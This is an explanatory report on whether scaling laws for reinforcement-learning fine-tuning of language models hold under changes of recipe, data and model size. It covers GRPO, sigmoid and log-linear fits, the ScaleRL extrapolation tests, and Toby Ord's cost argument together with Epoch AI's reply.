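# Do Scaling Laws for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning Hold When Recipes, Data and Model Size Change?

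## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works and what its scaling laws say

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model generates answers to problems, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. AI companies use this stage to build "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the computing power they use for it has grown very quickly since 2024. An RL scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts performance from the computing power, data or model size used in RL. Researchers use these formulas to choose a training method for a large run, and forecasters use them to estimate what later models will be able to do. Both uses assume that the formula holds outside the runs it was fitted to, and researchers disagree about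 how far it does.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in an enormous body of text. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The value at the end of this stage is the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

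A pretrained model can continue a page of mathematics plausibly and will sometimes reach the right answer. RL fine-tuning aims to make it do so more often. In its most common form, it needs only problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known final number or a coding task with tests.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes several answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its own probabilities. The checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training code then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is called the answer's "advantage", and it is positive for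 answers that scored above the group average and negative for those that scored below it. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers it for the worse ones, within a limit on how far one update may move them. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes much less compute.

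Suppose that 4 of 16 answers to a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, it gets about +3.9, so a correct answer affects the model more when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, points out that all-correct groups become more frequent as training goes on, which shrinks the useful part of each batch. This is one reason to expect diminishing returns from a fixed set of problems.

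*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a large run of this kind. At each step, the model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the output, and this training used no worked solutions. The model's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

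### What the curves measure

Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) adopts a simple estimate for pretraining of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text. Making the prediction takes two of these operations, and working out the correction takes four.

RL compute is harder to count, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 graphics processors (GPUs) only generated answers. Researchers therefore often report GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) or the number of training steps. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, so a late step took more compute than an early one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended two runs from 200 to 350 steps,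 which multiplied the steps by 1.75 but nearly doubled the GPU-hours. A slope measured against steps therefore doesn't carry over directly to GPU-hours.

The vertical axis usually shows a success rate. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, in practice averaged over several attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k averages this over all problems.

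Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely on pass@k. On a test of two problems, a model that solves each problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@16 of about 0.81. A model that solves one problem 20% of the time and never solves the other also has a pass@1 of 0.10, but its pass@16 is about 0.49, and its pass@k can't exceed 0.50 however large k is.

The choice of test problems also matters. An RL run often trains on the same problems many times, so a rising score on them could partly reflect memorisation. Researchers therefore set aside some problems from the same source before training begins, and these form the held-out validation set. Khatri and colleagues withheld 1,000 from a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems and had the model answer each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. A held-out set guards against memorised answers, but because its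 problems are of the same kind as the training problems, a good score on it does not establish that the model has improved at anything else.

### The sigmoid law and the log-linear law

Two formulas dominate the literature. The sigmoid law, which Khatri and colleagues fitted to their runs, is an S-shaped curve when one plots performance against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

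R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute. R0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A. B sets the steepness of the curve, and a larger B means that more of the gain falls within a narrow range of compute around C_mid. Together, B and C_mid describe a run's efficiency, meaning how quickly it approaches its ceiling.

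As an invented example, suppose R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 1 and the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of its possible gain of 0.40 and its success rate is 0.40. The success rate rises to about 0.47 at 20,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 at 40,000 and about 0.56 at 100,000. The first doubling after the midpoint adds nearly seven percentage points, and the second adds a little over five. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.52 at 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 40,000, but its success rate would still never exceed 0.60.

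The log-linear law is a straight line on the same axes:

R(C) = R_ref + b log10(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is any convenient reference amount of compute, R_ref is the success rate at that amount, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If b is 0.15, ten times the compute adds 15 percentage points and a hundred times adds 30. This way of describing RL progress goes back to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1. It plotted pass@1 on the AIME against RL compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay roughly on a line. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reported log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, but against steps rather than compute.

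The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the two laws can agree closely there. In the invented example, the line tangent to the curve at its midpoint has a slope b of about 0.23. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derived the line as a first-order approximation to the sigmoid and chose it because they could not pin down the ceiling without very long runs. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the same runs and often could hardly tell them apart over the range of compute used for the fit. But the line has no ceiling, so far enough outside that range it predicts a success rate above 100%.

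### Why pretraining laws have a different form

Scaling laws for pretraining are older and have a better record, and much of the confidence in RL laws borrows from them. In their basic form they predict a loss:

L(C) = L_min + K / C^α

L_min is a floor, and K and α are fitted constants. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used a version with separate terms for model size and amount of data. They identified the floor with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their laws without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which means each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly 11%. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

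A loss of this kind has no upper limit, because the penalty grows without bound as the probability the model gives the true token approaches zero. The gap between the loss and its floor can also keep halving without ever reaching zero, so a straight-line plot of that gap on log-log axes can continue indefinitely. A success rate, by contrast, is a share of problems and cannot exceed 1. A model that already solves 90% of problems can gain at most ten percentage points, so a rising curve of success rates must eventually flatten.

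Well past the midpoint, though, the sigmoid is approximately a power law like those used for pretraining. The shortfall from the ceiling, A − R(C), becomes approximately (A − R0)(C_mid/C)^B. In the invented example, where B = 1, the shortfall is about 0.036 at 100,000 GPU-hours and 0.004 at a million, so ten times the compute removes about nine-tenths of it. The ceiling A thus corresponds to the floor L_min in pretraining. It need not be close to 1, and a forecaster usually has to estimate it from a stretch of the curve that has not yet levelled off.

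### Extending a run and leaving its regime

The constants in an RL scaling law are fitted to runs that used a particular recipe, meaning the full set of training choices: the algorithm, the loss, the batch size, the numerical precision, the limits on answer length and the rules for filtering problems. A law's regime is the recipe, data, model and range of compute used to fit it.

Such a law can be used for two kinds of prediction. The first, extrapolation within a recipe, predicts a longer run from its early part, with the same model, data and recipe. For example, a forecaster might fit the invented curve to the first 20,000 GPU-hours and read off the value at 40,000. The extrapolation ratio, the compute at the predicted point divided by the largest compute used in the fit, is then 2. Noise in the early measurements or instability in the run can make the prediction inaccurate, but A, B and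 C_mid at least refer to the same run throughout.

Transfer to a new regime means using the law to predict results with another recipe, other data, a different model or a very different amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues state their equation for a "fixed model and training data", and it has no term for model size or problem difficulty. Anyone who applies it to a model twice as large must either assume that the constants stay the same or add a separate rule for how they change. Pretraining laws have this limitation too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that slopes can differ between experimental regimes and concludes that a power law is a local empirical model.

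It isn't always obvious which of the two a forecaster is doing. At step 8,200 of the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and performance and answer length both jumped. An observer watching the AIME score would have seen one continuous run, but a curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps would have described a recipe that was no longer in use. Forecasts about the next generation of models nearly always involve such changes, usually several at once.

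Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about what RL scaling laws can support. Khatri and colleagues argue that a stable recipe scales predictably once it is fixed. In their run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the second half followed the curve fitted to the first. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that the slopes seen in OpenAI's first reasoning models still hold and make further gains from RL extremely expensive. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted laws that predicted larger runs well in each of two video games, but they doubt that any single law holds across arbitrary settings, partly because an RL system's training data change as it learns.

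## The case that a fixed recipe can be extrapolated

The most optimistic view of RL scaling laws is that RL fine-tuning can become nearly as predictable as pretraining once a developer finds a stable recipe and stops changing it. Khatri and colleagues made the fullest case for this, with experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A recipe that looks best after a short run can end up behind a slower one with a higher ceiling, so a developer who compares the latest scores from short runs may pick the wrong recipe for a long one. A fitted sigmoid separates a recipe's ceiling from how quickly the recipe approaches it. If the fit is reliable, the developer can estimate each ceiling early and drop the poor recipes. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khatri and colleagues say that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

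They used such comparisons to assemble a recipe called ScaleRL from existing methods, and then tested whether they could predict its results.

### How the test worked

The test used the average success rate on the 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, measured every 100 training steps. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. Most of their runs took about that long to go through the training problems once, and during that time the score rose quickly and almost linearly before settling into the sigmoid pattern. The cut-off is a rule of thumb. A later one left too few measurements to fit, and an earlier one often added noise.

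To fit the curve, they tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 possible midpoints, and found the best steepness B for each pair. They kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. Then they compared the extrapolated curve with measurements from later in the run.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters (8B) for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the fit used only the first 50,000. Even this run, at 7,400 steps, produced only about 75 measurements. A second run trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. That run lasted 45,000 GPU-hours, and the fit used the first 16,000. Shorter runs of the 8B model, with a smaller batch, tested a fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours against results up to 16,000.

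| Run | End of fit (GPU-hours) | End of run (GPU-hours) | Extrapolation ratio | Fitted ceiling (A) | Share of total gain at end of fit | Share of total gain at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.0 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
| 8B, larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |

The last two columns follow from putting the published values of B and C_mid into the sigmoid formula.

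### How closely the later points followed

In all three cases the later measurements lay close to the extended curve. Khatri and colleagues show this in plots but give no average prediction error. When they refit the longest run with all of its data, adding the second half raised the estimated ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 left the ceiling at 0.645, as did including the early hours.

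To judge whether a difference of that size exceeds the normal variation between runs, they trained the standard 8B set-up three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. The refit falls well within that margin. However, the margin comes from shorter runs, and nobody repeated the 100,000 GPU-hour run.

This is a good result, but the table shows that the test was less demanding than "predicting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours" suggests. By the end of the fit, the model had already made about 93% of the total gain that the curve allows. Over the next 50,000 GPU-hours, the curve rises by less than 5% of that total. Since the total gain can't exceed 0.645, the rise is at most about three percentage points, and a forecast of no further change would have been nearly right. The corresponding figure for Scout is just under six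 points.

The long run establishes that training stayed stable and that the score levelled off about where the fit had put the ceiling. Neither was guaranteed, since other recipes degraded with much less compute. The run is weaker evidence that large gains can be predicted. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter post by a researcher who works on open models, similarly says that a model often makes about 80% of its gain very early, and that the fitted curves help to find the run that will gain the last few percentage points.

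Predicting the ceiling from the steep part of the curve is harder. Most RL runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* covered only the early part of the curve, before it levelled off, and the data constrained a sigmoid fit at only one model size. By contrast, each of the three fits in the table used data extending past three times the compute at the curve's midpoint.

### Checks with other tasks and another team

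Khatri and colleagues repeated the exercise in several other settings. They changed one component of ScaleRL at a time, fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each variant's run, and continued the run to 16,000. The later points again stayed near the curves. They also raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000. This slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and a curve fitted to the early part of that run correctly predicted its later, higher scores.

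Another run trained the 8B model on mathematics and programming together, with a separate held-out set for each. Performance on each set followed its own sigmoid, and later measurements stayed on both curves. The fitted ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, within the margin of error of the 0.610 for mathematics alone. The ceiling for code was similar, at 0.615, but B was only 1.09, against 2.05 for mathematics, so the model approached it much more slowly. According to the fitted curves, the model had made 97% of its eventual gain in mathematics and 92% in code by 16,000 GPU-hours. One run can therefore need two sets of constants, and a forecast based only on the mathematics results would have misjudged how much the model could still improve in code. Khatri and colleagues call the result promising but preliminary, and they did not vary the mix of the two subjects.

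Cheng and colleagues came closest to an independent replication, using GRPO on a different model, Qwen3-14B-Base. When they nearly doubled the compute of their two runs, the fitted curves predicted mathematics scores and the average over all benchmarks well. The curves were less reliable for coding and planning, and scores on single benchmarks strayed further from them than the average did. This was a harder test than ScaleRL's in one respect, because the scores came from separate benchmarks rather than from problems withheld from the training set.

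### What AI companies have reported since

In April 2026, Meta wrote that large-scale RL is notoriously unstable but that its new training system "delivers smooth, predictable gains". Its evidence came from training Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reported log-linear growth on the training problems, where memorisation may have helped. It also reported that accuracy improved smoothly on a held-out set of tasks and concluded that the gains from RL "predictably generalize", but it did not say that this improvement was log-linear.

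Meta also measured compute in training steps, which may be a poor proxy here. The training penalised long reasoning. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then shortened its reasoning sharply, and then lengthened it again. If the same happened across the training problems, compute per step fell and rose during the run, so a trend that was linear in steps would not be linear in GPU-hours.

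Meta's post gives no GPU-hours for the RL, no fitted formula and no forecast made before the run finished. According to *Life After Llama*, an article about the release, Meta also did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an extrapolation ratio or check whether the recipe stayed the same. A smooth curve looks predictable in hindsight whether or not anyone predicted it. The Muse Spark report is also not a fully independent confirmation, since much of the ScaleRL team did its work at Meta.

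Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, made a stronger claim about scale in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It reported building the new coding model by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as its predecessor. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. Based on rising scores on its own benchmark, the company concluded that RL for coding can keep scaling "with predictable intelligence improvements", but it published no formula or advance forecast. It also changed the recipe. During RL, the new model learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of context space, a technique introduced with this version. The factor of 20 is therefore not an extrapolation ratio in the sense of the ScaleRL tests, but it is evidence that RL can keep producing gains over a much larger range of compute, at least when developers keep improving the method.

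### Short extrapolations

An obvious objection to the ScaleRL results is that extrapolation ratios of 2 to 3 are small, since forecasts usually span much more. Khatri and colleagues themselves note that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Zheng and colleagues' fits for two video games held over as much as a hundredfold increase, but those were different systems with a different measure of performance.

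Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to choose between recipes, and a modest extrapolation ratio is useful for that. Their comparison runs used up to 16,000 GPU-hours each, about a sixth of the longest run. If a fit to the first half of a run identifies the better recipe, the developer can skip the second half for every recipe that loses.

Extrapolating by a larger ratio within the same recipe might not help forecasting much anyway. Taken at face value, the curve for the longest run implies that going from 100,000 to a million GPU-hours would add at most about 1.5 percentage points on the held-out problems. Few developers would pay for that gain. They would instead change the data, the model or the recipe, and the fitted curve does not cover those changes.

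### Failed runs

The close fits also come from runs that stayed stable. The baseline recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and versions with individual improvements lasted until roughly 5,000 to 7,000. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO broke down after 6,000. Instability was often linked to answers being cut off at the length limit. When 10–15% of answers were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Runs with another loss function, GSPO, sometimes diverged mid-training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8B model but not for Scout, and a search for a software bug found none.

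Khatri and colleagues made their claim conditional from the start, as their abstract limits predictability to "stable, scalable recipes". They suggest checking this condition by tracking the share of answers that hit the length limit. With ScaleRL, that share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8B model, and below 2% throughout training on Scout.

A defender could argue that this is not circular, because the warning sign is separate from the score being predicted.

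So at least people who can monitor a run have some way to judge whether it meets the condition before it ends. But the share of cut-off answers sometimes rose as training went on, so a low share at the halfway point doesn't guarantee a stable second half. The GSPO failures also had no known cause. A forecaster needs a separate estimate of the chance that a run stays stable, which the successful fits don't provide.

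### Fixed model, fixed data

The last objection is that the equation applies only to a "fixed model and training data". Khatri and colleagues accept this limit and name laws that span pretraining compute, model size and RL data as a next step. The sigmoid form still reappeared each time they changed the setting, but the constants did not carry over. The standard 8B set-up had a fitted ceiling of 0.610, while the longest run, with its larger batch, levelled off near 0.65. Extending the standard curve to 100,000 GPU-hours would therefore have forecast too low a score. The accurate forecast required a new fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run.

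Interconnects also objects that the experiments give no information about the effect of different data or how to choose a base model. It calls for replicating them on different kinds of data, partly because 8B models can learn to solve most problems of this type from a simple set of worked examples.

Commercial practice often departs from the fixed-data condition. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that average and best-of-several scores on held-out tasks rose throughout RL. The model never trained on the same task twice, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation. But the company gave more weight to harder tasks late in training and occasionally added new rewards to correct unwanted behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the next version's improvement to a combination of more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. *Qwen-CUA*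 (2026) reports a similar cycle for a model that operates computer software. Its developers used each model to find weak areas, then refreshed both the supervised examples and the RL tasks before training the next one.

The evidence therefore indicates that a developer with a stable run that has begun to level off can predict its score on similar problems, at two to three times the compute, to within about two percentage points. An outside forecaster asking about next year's model usually has neither the early measurements nor any assurance that the recipe and data will stay the same.

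## Whether the slopes of OpenAI's first reasoning models still apply

Outside forecasters mostly have to work from the few charts that AI companies publish. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, read a slope off OpenAI's charts, combined it with the cost of training, and concluded that RL compute would soon be too expensive to scale much further.

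### The slope on the o1 chart

OpenAI showed two plots of o1's AIME score side by side, one against RL compute and one against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale. Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer a question, and it grows with the length of the model's reasoning. OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered almost exactly a factor of 100.

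Over that range, extra RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and extra inference compute raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. The slope b in the log-linear law is therefore about 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute for RL and 30 for inference. Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, so at half the slope it would take four in RL compute, a factor of 10,000. Without the rounding, the factor is about 4,300. Small errors in a slope become large errors in compute, so the 10,000 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

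Ord checked the slope against a chart from the launch video for o3, o1's successor, which used another version of the AIME. Over three tenfold increases in training for o1 and a fourth for o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that it most likely showed RL compute, because the least-trained version of o1 already scored about 25%, which would be surprising for a model with one ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute. On this reading, o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1.

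The second chart makes the slope more credible, but it combines results from two models whose recipes and data may have differed. The line also has almost no room to rise above 88%, and Ord presumes that it is the middle of an S-curve. He needed a measure other than the AIME score to say anything about later models.

### From the AIME to other tests

Ord compared models by the number of tokens they need to reach a given score. If RL has half the slope of inference, ten times as much RL compute should raise the score about as much as using three times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts fit this prediction, with o1 needing roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

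The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence. Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred a further tenfold increase from the trend he was checking. Released models also differ in more than their RL, and Ord himself had warned in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that comparing them inflates the apparent effect of RL. Correcting for that bias would strengthen his conclusion, though, because if other improvements produced part of the gain from o1 to o3, RL compute improved performance even less than he estimated.

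In the same essay, Ord tried to separate what RL adds at a fixed answer length from what it adds by making longer reasoning useful. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet release that he assumed was its base. He measured how far the base model's score fell below the reasoning model's trend of score against tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal answer length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
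|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord regards most of the benefit of RL as expensive even when the training is cheap, because developers pay for RL once but pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. The split also complicates his reading of the o1 chart, because OpenAI's post does not give the answer length at each point on the RL curve. That curve may therefore include some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

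### Why RL was cheap and then stopped being cheap

The part of the argument about compute does not depend on the slopes. If pretraining uses one unit of compute and RL uses r units, raising RL compute tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after a tenfold rise in RL | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
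| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| Equal | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| Ten times as large | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

In the first row, a tenfold increase in RL compute requires only about 9% more total training compute. Ord uses this to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, and he calls such early gains effectively free. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total compute of the previous training run, and later ones require nearly ten times.

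Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it. He thought another tenfold increase after GPT-5 might bring one more jump in reasoning ability, and expected that to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### The millionfold estimate

He estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to deliver a gain as large as the one between successive GPT models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each of those generations used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and earlier research suggested that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. That thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, and RL needs twice as many steps as inference, so it needs six, or a millionfold increase. For a developer with Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs, that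 would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each.

The first step is documented, but the conclusion also depends heavily on the other two. The exchange rate between training and inference assumes that a weaker model can match a stronger one by reasoning for longer. On some tasks it can't, because its score levels off first. The doubling comes from the AIME charts, and using the unrounded slopes reduces the million to about 285,000. In online discussion of the essay, Ord gave a figure of 100,000 for a gain equal to that from 100 times more pretraining in the early years.

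Figures from Anthropic allow a rough check. Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks, according to a Chinese news report on the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (0.902 to 0.904) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137.

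Ord estimates that ten times more pretraining compute improves a model as much as 1,000 times more RL compute. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, assuming about ten times as much pretraining compute, the factor Ord gives for the step from GPT-4. With ten times more RL compute, o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1. At that rate, a 10-point gain would take about 35 times more RL compute, not 1,000, and a full GPT-sized step would take about 1,200 times more. On Epoch AI's own index, o1 and o3 are only 4.4 points apart, which raises that last figure to roughly 36,000.

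This calculation is crude because it rests on one step between two models, and the improvement may have had other causes. The two models' scores also include the benefit of long reasoning, which GPT-4.5 lacked, so the calculation doesn't refute Ord's claim about gains at equal answer length. But if users are willing to pay for longer answers, a million looks 30 to 1,000 times too high.

### Does the slope have a cause?

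Ord had already proposed a reason for RL to be inefficient in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). In pretraining, a model gets at most about 16 bits of information from each token early on and perhaps 3 later. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets at most one bit for a whole answer. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for an answer of 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for a task that takes a million tokens. Ord added that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could raise them, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web page.

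A reader of the later essay objected that this mechanism doesn't explain the shallower slope. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining at every stage, the curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis but stay just as steep. For the slope to be shallower, learning must become less efficient as the run continues. Ord accepted the point and suggested a cause. In the R1-Zero run, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so total compute grew with the square of the steps. A hundred times more compute therefore allowed only ten times more steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the steps, the slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length.

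If this explanation is right, the slope depends partly on the recipe, since a developer can limit answer length. The same reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, rather than three times as many. That implies 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute for a GPT-sized step, which is close to the range from the index scores.

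### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of the argument, including that longer reasoning is often a more efficient way to improve on tasks the model can already solve, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it disputes how long the cost will last. The price of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at around a third of the cost.

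Epoch AI also doubts the slope itself, because Ord read it from a few points on an axis without numbers and because scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The o3 chart weakens this objection somewhat. It gives nearly the same slope over a wider range, and in its own 2025 analysis, Epoch AI read the chart's axis as Ord did.

A more serious problem is that the slope may be out of date. RL was a small part of OpenAI's training costs when it built o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to use RL compute efficiently. Epoch AI expects that algorithms have improved since then, and that better and more varied environments have helped most. It cites the ScaleRL experiments to show how much the method matters. The new recipe in those experiments had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the experiments used far less compute than the training of o1 or o3.

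Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold steps, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, the same as for inference, and his factor of a million would fall to 1,000. But the ScaleRL result comes from comparing two recipes in one small set-up, and it does not establish that the slope at OpenAI has doubled. Ord's trend also covers o1, o3 and perhaps GPT-5, so it already includes the effect of whatever OpenAI improved between them. If those improvements left the slope at about 15 points per tenfold increase, a forecaster needs some reason to expect the next ones to make it steeper.

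An improvement can also help without changing the slope. A recipe that reaches every score with a tenth of the compute shifts the whole line to the left. At Ord's slope, that is a one-time gain of about 15 points at the same compute. Epoch AI's reply does not distinguish this kind of improvement from one that changes the slope, and it is rarely possible to do so from published charts.

### What Ord conceded and what he kept

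In the discussion of Ord's essay, one critic argued that more RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, so it gives models abilities that their predecessors could not have gained from any amount of thinking. The critic expected the next three tenfold increases in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last three. Ord replied that he had never denied that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and that most of RL's value came from this, but that developers then have to pay for the reasoning every time the model is used.

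They still disagreed about how much customers would pay. The critic thought they would pay much more for systems that complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that ordinary consumers would. Many of them spend about a dollar a day on AI, and he thought ten dollars was near the limit for most. He accepted that some industrial users, such as those in coding, might pay 100 or 1,000 times more per query.

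Ord also conceded that one sentence in his conclusion, about losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, came across more strongly than he intended. His main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to AI progress than before. He also expected progress to slow, but described that as a secondary claim because automation of AI research or a fall in funding could change the overall pace.

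### RL's share of training compute

The compute argument depends on which row of the table developers have reached, and public evidence on that is poor even for the best-documented model. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, while Epoch AI estimated about 20% for R1 in 2025, based on roughly 2 trillion generated tokens. DeepSeek's published settings favour the lower figure, at least for R1-Zero, because its 5.3 million answers would total only about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every one had reached the length limit.

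Other early models used less. Epoch AI put the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at less than 0.01%. But both models were first trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of what it takes to advance the frontier. In June 2025, the chip and AI analysis firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. The Grok 4 chart a month later suggested the two were roughly equal, but it also had no numbers. Cursor said more clearly that post-training exceeded pretraining for Composer 1.5, though that is a specialised coding model.

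IT之家 reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training, and many used far less. That total comes with no separate figure for RL, but RL cannot have used more than the total, so RL compute in those models would be at most about 170 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

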